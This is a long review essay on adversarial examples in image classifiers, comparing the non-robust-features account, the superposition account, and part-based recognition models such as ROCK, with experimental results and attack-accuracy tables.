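Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A measure of how furry an image looks would qualify. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the dataset, and label the two classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

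$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has picked the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on clean images, but its average agreement under attack is below zero.

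A feature computed as a weighted sum of the pixels might have an agreement of 0.8 with the label. If an attacker can shift the feature by 0.1, its agreement under attack is still 0.7, so it is robust. Another such feature might have an agreement of only 0.3 and spread its weight over so many pixels that the attacker can shift it by 0.5. Its agreement under attack is then −0.2, so it tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss.

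The group worked out exactly the case where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. The model fits the clouds by maximum likelihood, then classifies a point $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu$. Dividing by the covariance gives a large weight to any direction in which the data vary little. If the mean is 0.1 in two directions, one with variance 0.01 and the other with variance 1, the weights are 10 and 0.1. An attacker therefore pushes along the low-variance direction, where a short step changes the score most.

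Adversarial training with a small L2 budget leaves the means alone but changes the covariance that the model learns to

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137 and the variance of 1 becomes 1.19. The weight on the low-variance direction falls by a factor of nearly 14, while the other weight falls by only 16%. The model gives up accurate evidence because an attacker could forge it cheaply.

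### Training on images with the wrong labels

The group's best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that helps with clean images.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and add a small perturbation (an L2 distance of at most 0.5) that makes the network see the target class.
3. Replace the image's label with the target class. A picture that any person would call a dog now has the label "frog".
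4. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The target is random in one version and follows a fixed rule in the other, such as every dog becoming a frog. The group also used Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
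|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content would label every clean dog a frog and score close to zero. To score 43.7%, the new network must have learned to recognize frogs from perturbations on pictures of dogs.

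*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a world in which adversarial examples are just bugs, where a network puts weight on a direction unrelated to real frogs. A new network trained on the perturbations would learn the same useless direction and fail on clean images.

The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the fragile patterns are in the data, separate networks will find many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-rule images made with the network ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally instead, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from the fixed-rule images.

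A companion experiment tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. For each training image, the group altered an unrelated image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to the original, then gave the altered image the original's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images was somewhat robust on the normal test set, although its training included no adversarial examples.

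### Did visible features leak in?

An attack that pushes a picture towards "frog" might add a faint visible trace, such as a green tint. With random targets, that trace would be the only visible clue that matched the label, and a network could learn from it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces of robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version.

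Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-rule version for this reason. In that version, the dog's whole visible appearance is associated with the label "frog", and a trace of green cannot outweigh it.

The formal definition is easier to criticize, because it includes features whose fragile part predicts nothing. For example, adding a term that is zero on every real image but varies wildly on images very close to real ones makes a robust feature completely fragile, while leaving it just as useful. Engstrom and colleagues credit Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) with a construction of this kind, and accept that their definition allows it. But a new network could not have learned anything about clean images from perturbations that changed only the useless term, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

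### Adversarial examples that contain no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool one network and mean nothing to any other. He trained a target network $f$ and ten more networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starts. His attack minimises

$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

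so the perturbation must fool $f$ while the ten others still give the correct label $y$. At 8/255 it fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD at 99.6%. When Nakkiran tried the images on a freshly trained network, PGD's examples produced the intended wrong class in 52.1% of cases and his own in 0.8%.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that shifts every label by one. With his perturbations, the new network classified 2.5% of clean test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It learned as if its training images had not been perturbed, so adversarial examples can be bugs.

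Ilyas and colleagues accepted this. Their paper cites Nakkiran's construction in a footnote, and their reply to him added that an attacker could still exploit useful fragile features even if the bugs were removed. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer to other networks nor are useful as training data, and that their theory predicts the two properties would disappear together.

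According to the same replies, networks trained on fixed-rule images learn the invisible pattern better than the visible one. This seems to depend on the attack. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD at 8/255, the network gave 23.7% of clean images their correct label and 40.4% the shifted one. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it gave 33.2% the correct label and 27.3% the shifted one.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran then trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 were enough to change this network's answer on almost every test image, although it had been robust after one pass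 through the data. Memorising wrong labels is enough to cause fragility, so a vision model with ideal features could still have adversarial examples if it overfits.

### Do the features survive a change of training method?

Ilyas and colleagues tested usefulness only with networks that learn from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should also help under other kinds of training. They compared four:

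- supervised learning from labels;
- contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image;
- masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches;
- diffusion models, which learn to remove noise.

They used Ilyas's rebuilding procedure to make one dataset from a robust network's features and another from an ordinary network's. They trained on each dataset in all four ways, added a linear classifier, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy from the same kind of training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. With supervised training alone, Ilyas's original results give ratios of 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

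This is a stronger objection to calling the patterns "features", as Ilyas's title does, than to the relabelling result. A model that fills in missing patches could easily ignore a faint pattern that predicts the label well, because the pattern contributes almost nothing to the model's error. The pattern is still useful for the task most classifiers are trained on.

Li's group also found that adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between models trained in different ways, even when those models shared an architecture. Changing the training objective may therefore change a model's weaknesses more than changing its architecture does.

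Their criticism of the rebuilt "robust" dataset was more damaging. At 4/255, an ordinary network trained on it had a robust accuracy of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, far below the adversarially trained network that supplied the features. In the worst of the four kinds of training, robust accuracy was 0.23%. Training on the rebuilt data therefore provides only a little of the robustness that adversarial training does.

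### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition account starts from the view, held by many researchers, that a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. The network measures a feature's strength by projecting the layer's output onto that direction. Features at right angles do not affect each other's measurements, but two dimensions have room for only two such features.

A third will fit if the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

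$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \quad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \quad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_i \cdot v_j = -\tfrac12$$

An image that contains only feature 1, at strength 1, gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its strength. This error does little harm overall if the features rarely occur together. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of images appear together in about 1 image in 10,000.

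An attacker can make them coincide. If an image contains feature 1 at strength 1, adding 0.2 of feature 2 and 0.2 of feature 3 lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.8, without any direct change to feature 1. In general, if feature $i$ has strength $a_i$, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where the sum is the interference from all the others.

A network with hundreds of dimensions can represent a great many features as directions that are almost at right angles, so each feature leaks only slightly into the others. Suppose 100 features each leak a tenth of their strength into a target feature. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.05, with signs chosen so that the effects add up, moves the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only 0.05. A network can learn to filter out values below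 a threshold such as 0.2, which removes the random leakage but not the attack.

How much the overlap helps the attacker depends on how the perturbation is limited. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, a direct push on the target would move it by only 0.05, a tenth as far as the leaks move it. If the limit is on total L2 length, the 100 pushes have a length of 0.5, and a direct push of that length would move the target just as far as the leaks do. The best mixture of the two, at the same length, moves the target by 0.71.

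Elhage, Hume and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2022). In one example, they trained a small network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. Once they were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, it began to store more features than it had dimensions, which is called superposition. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension.

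### Gorton and Lewis's evidence

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. It offers four lines of evidence.

One theoretical argument is that superposition could explain six facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look noisy if an attack nudges many unrelated features. Superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment. A perturbation towards "frog" would combine traces of many genuine features that interfere with "frog", so a network trained on it would still learn something real. The paper reports no test of this explanation.

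Gorton and Lewis's next two lines of evidence come from networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition across 30 networks by changing how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. Their measure of superposition was the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units, which is roughly the number of stored features per dimension. They attacked each network with a perturbation whose L2 norm was a tenth of the average input's. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

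Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, although Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide the effect rather than create it. They also ran the test in reverse by training new networks on equal parts clean and adversarial inputs. For the same data, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attack better than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of features also matters.

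The fourth line of evidence concerns ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier, trained on ImageNet. Nobody can directly observe the true features of such a network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that reconstruct a layer's output by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Crowded features should be harder to reconstruct this way. With 8, 16 or 32 active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the layer outputs of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks.

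Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18 and see whether the network became robust, so less crowding could be a side effect of adversarial training. Adversarial training may also lower the reconstruction error simply by discarding information, because a layer that carries less information is easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for anything other than reduced superposition that could lower the error.

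They also counted how many dictionary entries each image activates. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 on average and a PGD example 351, which is consistent with an attack that activates many features at once. A one-step example activated only 128, even though one-step attacks also often fool undefended networks.

### Does adversarial training always reduce crowding?

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They too used sparse autoencoders, but measured how evenly a layer divides its activity among the dictionary entries. If entry $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

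$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$, and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

The group adversarially trained many networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. With two classes, the number of effective features increased, at most doubling. With ten classes, it often fell, by up to 60%. The change also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class problems. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

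These results contradict the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. They may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska's group found that harder tasks lead networks to use fewer features. The two groups also used different measures. Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error, while Bereska's group measured the spread of activity, and neither directly measured how much an attacker can gain from the overlap between features.

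### Predicting the attack from the overlap

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the account more exact with a small linear network. The network receives evidence for $k$ classes, passes it through $m$ dimensions, and has to name the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can always be computed, even after an attack. When $m$ equalled $k$, the network gave each class its own direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. With fewer dimensions than classes, adversarial examples appeared. Superposition is therefore enough to cause fragility, though Stevinson and colleagues do not say it is necessary.

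The best perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ holds the weights into the bottleneck and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class directions. PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weaker evidence for crowding than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of class $k$'s lead over class $j$, which PGD would follow with or without crowding.

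The transfer result is more informative. When features occurred independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the group made features occur together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, attacks transfer because similar data produce similar overlaps, even if no feature is fragile by itself.

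For photographs, the group trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) with a narrow layer before the class scores. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. When the layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.89, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded, so crowding among the class directions cannot be the main reason they work.

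Crowding may matter more in networks with many classes. ResNet-18 uses 512 dimensions to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the class directions cannot all be at right angles. Heavy regularisation can also crowd a layer that has more dimensions than it needs. Increasing the penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions a CIFAR-10 transformer used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

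### How crowded are the neurons?

The idea of superposition owes much to a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron seemed to detect two unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He attributes the apparent superposition to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He reports that with ordinary architectural improvements and the same training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

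The summary also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Work on language models gives Cammarata some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using individual neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Their co-authors include Owen Lewis, who wrote the 2025 paper on superposition with Gorton.

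If each neuron has one clear job like this, the hidden layers may contain less of the overlap that Gorton and Lewis's explanation depends on, which would count against superposition as the cause of adversarial examples. But the network would be no safer from attack, because a neuron with one clear job can still be fragile. A detector of V shapes, for example, adds up small contributions from many earlier neurons, and an attacker can shift them all in the same direction.

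### Where the accounts part, and what follows for vision

Both accounts attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to the training data and imply that an attack uses something the network had good reason to learn. They differ on whether a feature is fragile in itself. For Ilyas and colleagues, a faint texture that predicts "cat" is fragile because a small change to the pixels can reverse it, and a network with unlimited room for features would still use it. For Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Researchers could test the two accounts by widening a network without adversarial training and confirming that its features overlap less. Only the superposition account predicts that the network would then be much more robust.

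If Ilyas's group is right, training a network to identify an object's parts is not enough to make it robust. A detector trained to find ears will use any pattern correlated with ears, including patterns people cannot see, unless something in its training prevents this. The group concluded that robust and interpretable models need human priors built explicitly into training. Part labels supply one such prior, but they don't restrict which pixels the model uses to find each part.

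If superposition is the main cause, the number of dimensions matters more. A model that represents parts, their positions and their relations stores more information than a model that only names the object. Without extra dimensions, its features could overlap more than those of the classifier it replaces. Using separate neurons for each part would reduce the overlap but require a larger network, and Gorton and Lewis expect some trade-off of this kind to be unavoidable.

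Ilyas's two-cloud example is also relevant to models that learn how images arise. Its classifier is generative and learns the distribution of each class perfectly, but it is still fragile because the low-variance direction does separate the classes.

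## The view that recognition should go through object parts

Ilyas's group concluded that robust models need human priors built into their training. One of the oldest such priors in vision research is that objects consist of parts joined in a particular way, such as a bird's head, torso and wings. The case for part-based models rests partly on a theory of how people see and partly on the shortcomings of networks that learn only from whole images and their labels.

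### Recognition by components

In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise an object by breaking it into simple solid shapes such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called these shapes geons and thought that about 36 kinds would be enough, much as 44 phonemes are enough for every English word. Thirty-six geons give 46,656 ordered triples, before counting the ways the three geons can fit together. Their arrangement also matters, since a curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a cup, while the same handle across the top makes a pail.

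The theory divides recognition into stages:

1. Extract the edges, which turns the image into something like a line drawing.
2. Split the drawing at deep concavities, where one part usually meets another. At the same time, note simple properties of the edges, such as whether they are straight or curved, parallel or symmetrical.
3. Use these properties to decide which geon each region shows.
4. Compare the geons and their arrangement with objects in memory. A partial match can be enough, so a chair with a missing leg is still a chair.

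The edge properties are categorical, and people can detect them without precise measurement. They stay the same from most viewpoints, and a few points along an edge are enough to establish them. Biederman gave colour and texture a secondary role in recognising objects with a definite shape, but he suspected that people rely on them to identify materials such as sand and water.

Macmillan's textbook figure *Support for Biederman's recognition-by-components theory* illustrates some of the evidence. A drawing of an aeroplane is still recognisable with only two of its nine components. In another test, people shown line drawings with pieces missing recognised the objects only if the connections between neighbouring components remained.

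To fool a computer that recognised objects this way, an attacker who could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range would have to make the computer mistake, say, a cylinder for a cone. The theory's tolerance applies only after the edges have been found. Biederman called edge extraction that matches a person's "an as yet unrealized accomplishment". A machine would probably use a neural network for this step, and an attacker could target that network.

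### Texture in place of shape

Ordinary networks seem to rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite this finding, by Robert Geirhos and others, in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*. (This is a different group from the one that disputed Ilyas's account of features.) Li and Wang's group ran a similar test on pictures of people repainted with the texture of dogs. When the only choices were "person" and "dog", an ordinary ResNet-50 picked "dog" for 77.2% of the pictures. Their part-based model picked "dog" for 54.1%, so it relied less on texture but still followed it more often than not.

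Relying on shape doesn't by itself protect a network from attack. An adversarial perturbation leaves the visible texture as intact as the visible shape, and a network can detect shapes using pixel patterns that are easy to disturb.

### More combinations than any dataset can hold

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, argue that training on ever more images will never be enough. They imagine a graphics program that draws one object using 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, the program can draw $10^{39}$ different pictures. They estimate that a person sees about $10^9$ images a year. Real scenes also contain many objects, which can hide one another in a vast number of ways.

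Networks trained on a limited sample of these combinations can fail on the rest. One detector's score for finding a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the viewpoint. Adding a guitar to a photograph of a monkey in the jungle led a network to mistake the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird.

Yuille and Liu expect part of the solution to be compositional models, which build objects from reusable parts according to a set of rules. If a model could learn the 13 settings separately, it would have to cover 13,000 values instead of $10^{39}$ combinations. As evidence, they point to CAPTCHAs, the distorted and overlapping letters that websites asked visitors to read to show they were human. A compositional model that treated the shape and appearance of letters separately did well on them, while the deep networks of the time did much worse.

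This is a good argument about unfamiliar scenes, but adversarial examples don't require an unfamiliar scene. The attacker starts with a picture that the network already classifies correctly and leaves the object, pose and lighting alone. Yuille and Liu attribute adversarial examples partly to finite datasets, because every training image has infinitely many close neighbours that the network has never seen. The same is true of a compositional model's training images. Yuille and Liu expect compositional models to be harder to fool because these models contain fuller knowledge of each object. But they concede that attackers can target any vision algorithm, and that most alternatives to deep networks would be much easier to attack.

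### Constellations and deformable parts

Part-based recognition was common before deep learning. Constellation models, which date from the 1990s, described an object as a loose arrangement of parts. They looked for the positions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that maximised a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i(x_i) + \log \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{object})}{p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{no object})}$$

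Here $d_i(x_i)$ is the response of the detector for part $i$ at position $x_i$. The second term is large when the layout is typical of the object. A face with its mouth above its eyes could score high on the first term but would score low on the second.

Deformable part models also matched local templates in a flexible arrangement. They were the best method on PASCAL, a standard test of object detection, until deep networks overtook them. Researchers then largely abandoned explicit parts because the older models were less accurate. More recent work uses explicit parts again but finds them with a deep network.

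### How ROCK recognises a bird

Li and colleagues named their model ROCK, for "Recognizing Object by Components with human prior Knowledge". It classifies a 224-by-224-pixel photograph in five steps.

1. A convolutional network produces a grid of 28 by 28 squares. For each square, it gives a probability for the background and for every part of every class. "Bird head" and "dog head" are separate labels.
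2. ROCK then takes each class in turn and considers only that class's parts. A square counts as background if the background is at least as probable as all the class's parts combined. Otherwise the square receives the label of the most probable part.
3. Some squares get the wrong label, so ROCK keeps only the largest connected region for each part.
4. Each class has a list of linkage rules, which state which parts should touch. In one of the datasets, a bird's head, wings, tail and feet should each touch its body. A link is present if the two regions together form one connected region.
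5. Every link that is present has a match strength $P_r$, the sum of the part probabilities over all the squares in both regions. The score for class $c$ is a weighted average over the class's links:

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

$N_r$ is the number of times link $r$ occurs in the training images, and $m_r$ is 1 if the link is present and 0 otherwise. The predicted class is the one with the highest score.

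Suppose the training images contain 900 links between a bird's head and torso and 100 between its torso and wing. In a new photograph, the probabilities add up to 35 for the head, 15 for the torso and 5 for the wing. The match strengths are then 50 and 20, and the bird's score is

$$\frac{900 \times 50 + 100 \times 20}{1000} = 47$$

If the head no longer touches the torso, the first link contributes nothing and the score falls to 2. A dog score of 10, previously far behind, would now be the highest.

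An attacker can achieve this without hiding the head, just by making the network mistake the few squares where the head meets the torso for background. But $m_r$ jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient, and standard PGD cannot find this weakness.

The network learns only to label parts. ROCK uses the linkage rules only when it classifies a new image.

### ROCK without adversarial training

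Li and colleagues used three datasets. Face-Body has 23,534 pictures of either a face or a body. Pascal-Part-C has 8,609 pictures in ten classes, such as cats and buses, and PartImageNet-C has 20,509 pictures in 125 classes, most of them animals. They compared ROCK with three ordinary classifiers: ResNet-50, the larger ResNeXt-101, and a modified ResNet-50 with almost the same layers as ROCK. All four had similar clean accuracy. On Pascal-Part-C, ROCK scored 80.7% and the others scored between 80.0% and 81.7%.

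They first tried transfer attacks, using adversarial examples made for the ordinary classifiers at 8/255. On PartImageNet-C, ROCK correctly classified 33.9% of the PGD examples made for ResNet-50, while the better of the other two networks classified 12.0% correctly. When the examples came from the modified ResNet-50, ROCK's lead shrank from 21.9 percentage points to 4.5. Some of its apparent robustness therefore came from the difference in architecture between the model under attack and the model that supplied the examples.

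Query attacks use the model's outputs on chosen images and don't need its gradients. One such attack, SPSA, estimates the slope of the model's scores from random samples. On Pascal-Part-C, ROCK's accuracy under SPSA at 8/255 was 52.3%, while no ordinary classifier exceeded 10.8%. Another, RayS, uses only the final label, and it reduced ROCK's accuracy to 22.5% at 4/255. ResNet-50's accuracy was nearly the same under both attacks, 10.7% with SPSA and 9.8% with RayS, so SPSA seems to have been unusually ineffective against ROCK.

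For white-box attacks, the group needed substitutes for the missing gradient. They designed five adaptive attacks, each with 40 steps of PGD:

- The untargeted attack pushes every square away from its correct part.
- The targeted attack pushes the part map towards that of another image, for example from a bird's to a cat's.
- The background attack tries to erase all the parts.
- The random attack aims for a random label in each square, which breaks up the connected regions.
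- The importance attack ignores the link check and attacks the rest of the weighted score.

They also ran AutoAttack, using the gradient from whichever of the five had worked best.

| Dataset | Budget | ResNet-50 | Best ordinary classifier | ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-Body | 1/255 | 72.3% | 83.9% | 87.4% |
| Face-Body | 2/255 | 12.0% | 18.7% | 43.3% |
| Pascal-Part-C | 1/255 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 23.3% |
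| Pascal-Part-C | 2/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | 0.5/255 | 19.3% | 22.2% | 28.7% |
| PartImageNet-C | 1/255 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% |

ROCK is ahead in every row, but these budgets are very small. The smallest is half a brightness step, which is too fine for an ordinary image file to record. Any perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so the table also implies that ROCK's robust accuracy on Pascal-Part-C at 8/255 is at most 5.7%. The earlier figure of 52.3% was higher only because SPSA is a poor attack on this model.

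Even the white-box figures may overstate ROCK's robustness. None of the five attacks specifically targets the places where two parts meet. The group also reported accuracy under the strongest single adaptive attack, whereas an attacker could try all five on each image and keep whichever worked. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), which describes a newer collection of part labels, warns that the step without a gradient could lead researchers to overestimate ROCK's robustness.

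The group removed pieces of the model one at a time, and the results suggest how much its robustness depends on the link check, the step that PGD cannot follow. On Pascal-Part-C at 1/255, the modified ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 5.4% under PGD. A network that labelled whole objects square by square reached 14.4%, and part labels raised this to 19.4%. The link check raised it to 27.5% and the weights to 28.2%. At 2/255, accuracy was 1.7% with part labels alone and 8.1% with the link check, so most of the remaining accuracy depended on that check. ROCK also led the best ordinary classifier under RayS, an attack that doesn't use gradients, by 22.5% to 12.2% at 4/255, which is some evidence that its robustness isn't only due to PGD's failure to follow the link check.

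The parts didn't need to be ones people would name. For 45 classes, the group replaced the human labels with regions that an algorithm found by itself, and derived the linkage rules from how often those regions touched. At 1/255, this version of ROCK was 19.6% accurate, compared with 22.6% for the version with human labels and 8.0% for the best ordinary classifier. Clean accuracy fell more, from 69.1% with human labels to 61.0%.

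### ROCK with adversarial training

Adversarial training made all the models far more robust and reduced ROCK's lead. The group tried four versions of adversarial training at 8/255 on Pascal-Part-C and PartImageNet-C, leaving out Face-Body because it has only two classes. Under AutoAttack at that budget, ROCK beat the best ordinary classifier by between 1.3 and 4.0 percentage points. With the strongest version on Pascal-Part-C, ROCK scored 31.7% and the best ordinary classifier 28.8%. But with standard PGD training, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ROCK on Pascal-Part-C at 4/255, by 49.5% to 49.0%.

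The best ordinary classifier was usually ResNeXt-101, which has about four times as many parameters as ROCK. When the group built ROCK on a similar network, ROCK's robust accuracy rose to 33.1% on Pascal-Part-C and 20.4% on PartImageNet-C, 4.3 and 6.2 points above ResNeXt-101.

ROCK's designers had trained it on examples from the random attack. On Pascal-Part-C at 8/255, the most heavily trained version was 42.7% accurate under that attack but only 32.6% accurate under the importance attack. Since accuracy differed by ten points between two of the designers' own attacks, a sixth attack could plausibly lower it further.

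### A part-based model with gradients throughout

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues, 2022) avoided the missing gradient by replacing hand-written rules with a small trained classifier. A segmenter built on ResNet-50 first labels every pixel with a part or as background. The classifier then identifies the object from these part maps alone. The whole model has 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary ResNet-50.

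The classifier comes in two main versions. "Downsampled" averages each part map over a 4-by-4 grid, which keeps only a rough idea of where the part is. "Bounding-Box" reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the position of its centre (two numbers) and its spread in each direction (two more). If $p(h)$ is the share of a part that lies in row $h$, the vertical centre and spread are

$$\bar h = \sum_h p(h)\,h, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\sum_h p(h)\,(h-\bar h)^2}$$

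A part with half its weight in row 10 and half in row 20 has its centre at row 15 and a spread of 5 rows. The centre and spread change smoothly with the pixels, so gradients can pass from the class scores back to the image.

The group trained the two stages together on a combined loss,

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{class}} + w\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

where $w$ sets the importance of labelling the parts correctly. For adversarial training, they searched for the perturbation that most increased the classification loss and then computed both terms on the altered image.

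Their three datasets were Part-ImageNet, with 24,095 images in 11 broad classes such as "bird" and "reptile"; Cityscapes, with 29,728 images of people or vehicles; and PASCAL-Part, with 3,662 images in five classes. They used either standard adversarial training with PGD or TRADES, which penalises the network for giving different answers to clean and altered images. The weight on this penalty is adjustable, and a small weight keeps clean accuracy high but gives less robustness. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

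| Training | Model | Part-ImageNet | Cityscapes | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7% / 37.7% | 79.5% / 68.4% | 47.1% / 37.8% |
| PGD | Downsampled | 85.6% / 39.4% | 94.8% / 70.2% | 49.6% / 38.5% |
| PGD | Bounding-Box | 86.5% / 39.2% | 94.2% / 69.9% | 52.2% / 38.5% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6% / 7.7% | 96.7% / 52.5% | 80.2% / 12.6% |
| TRADES | Downsampled | 90.9% / 19.8% | 97.1% / 62.5% | 83.1% / 29.9% |
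| TRADES | Bounding-Box | 90.8% / 24.1% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 88.5% / 29.5% |

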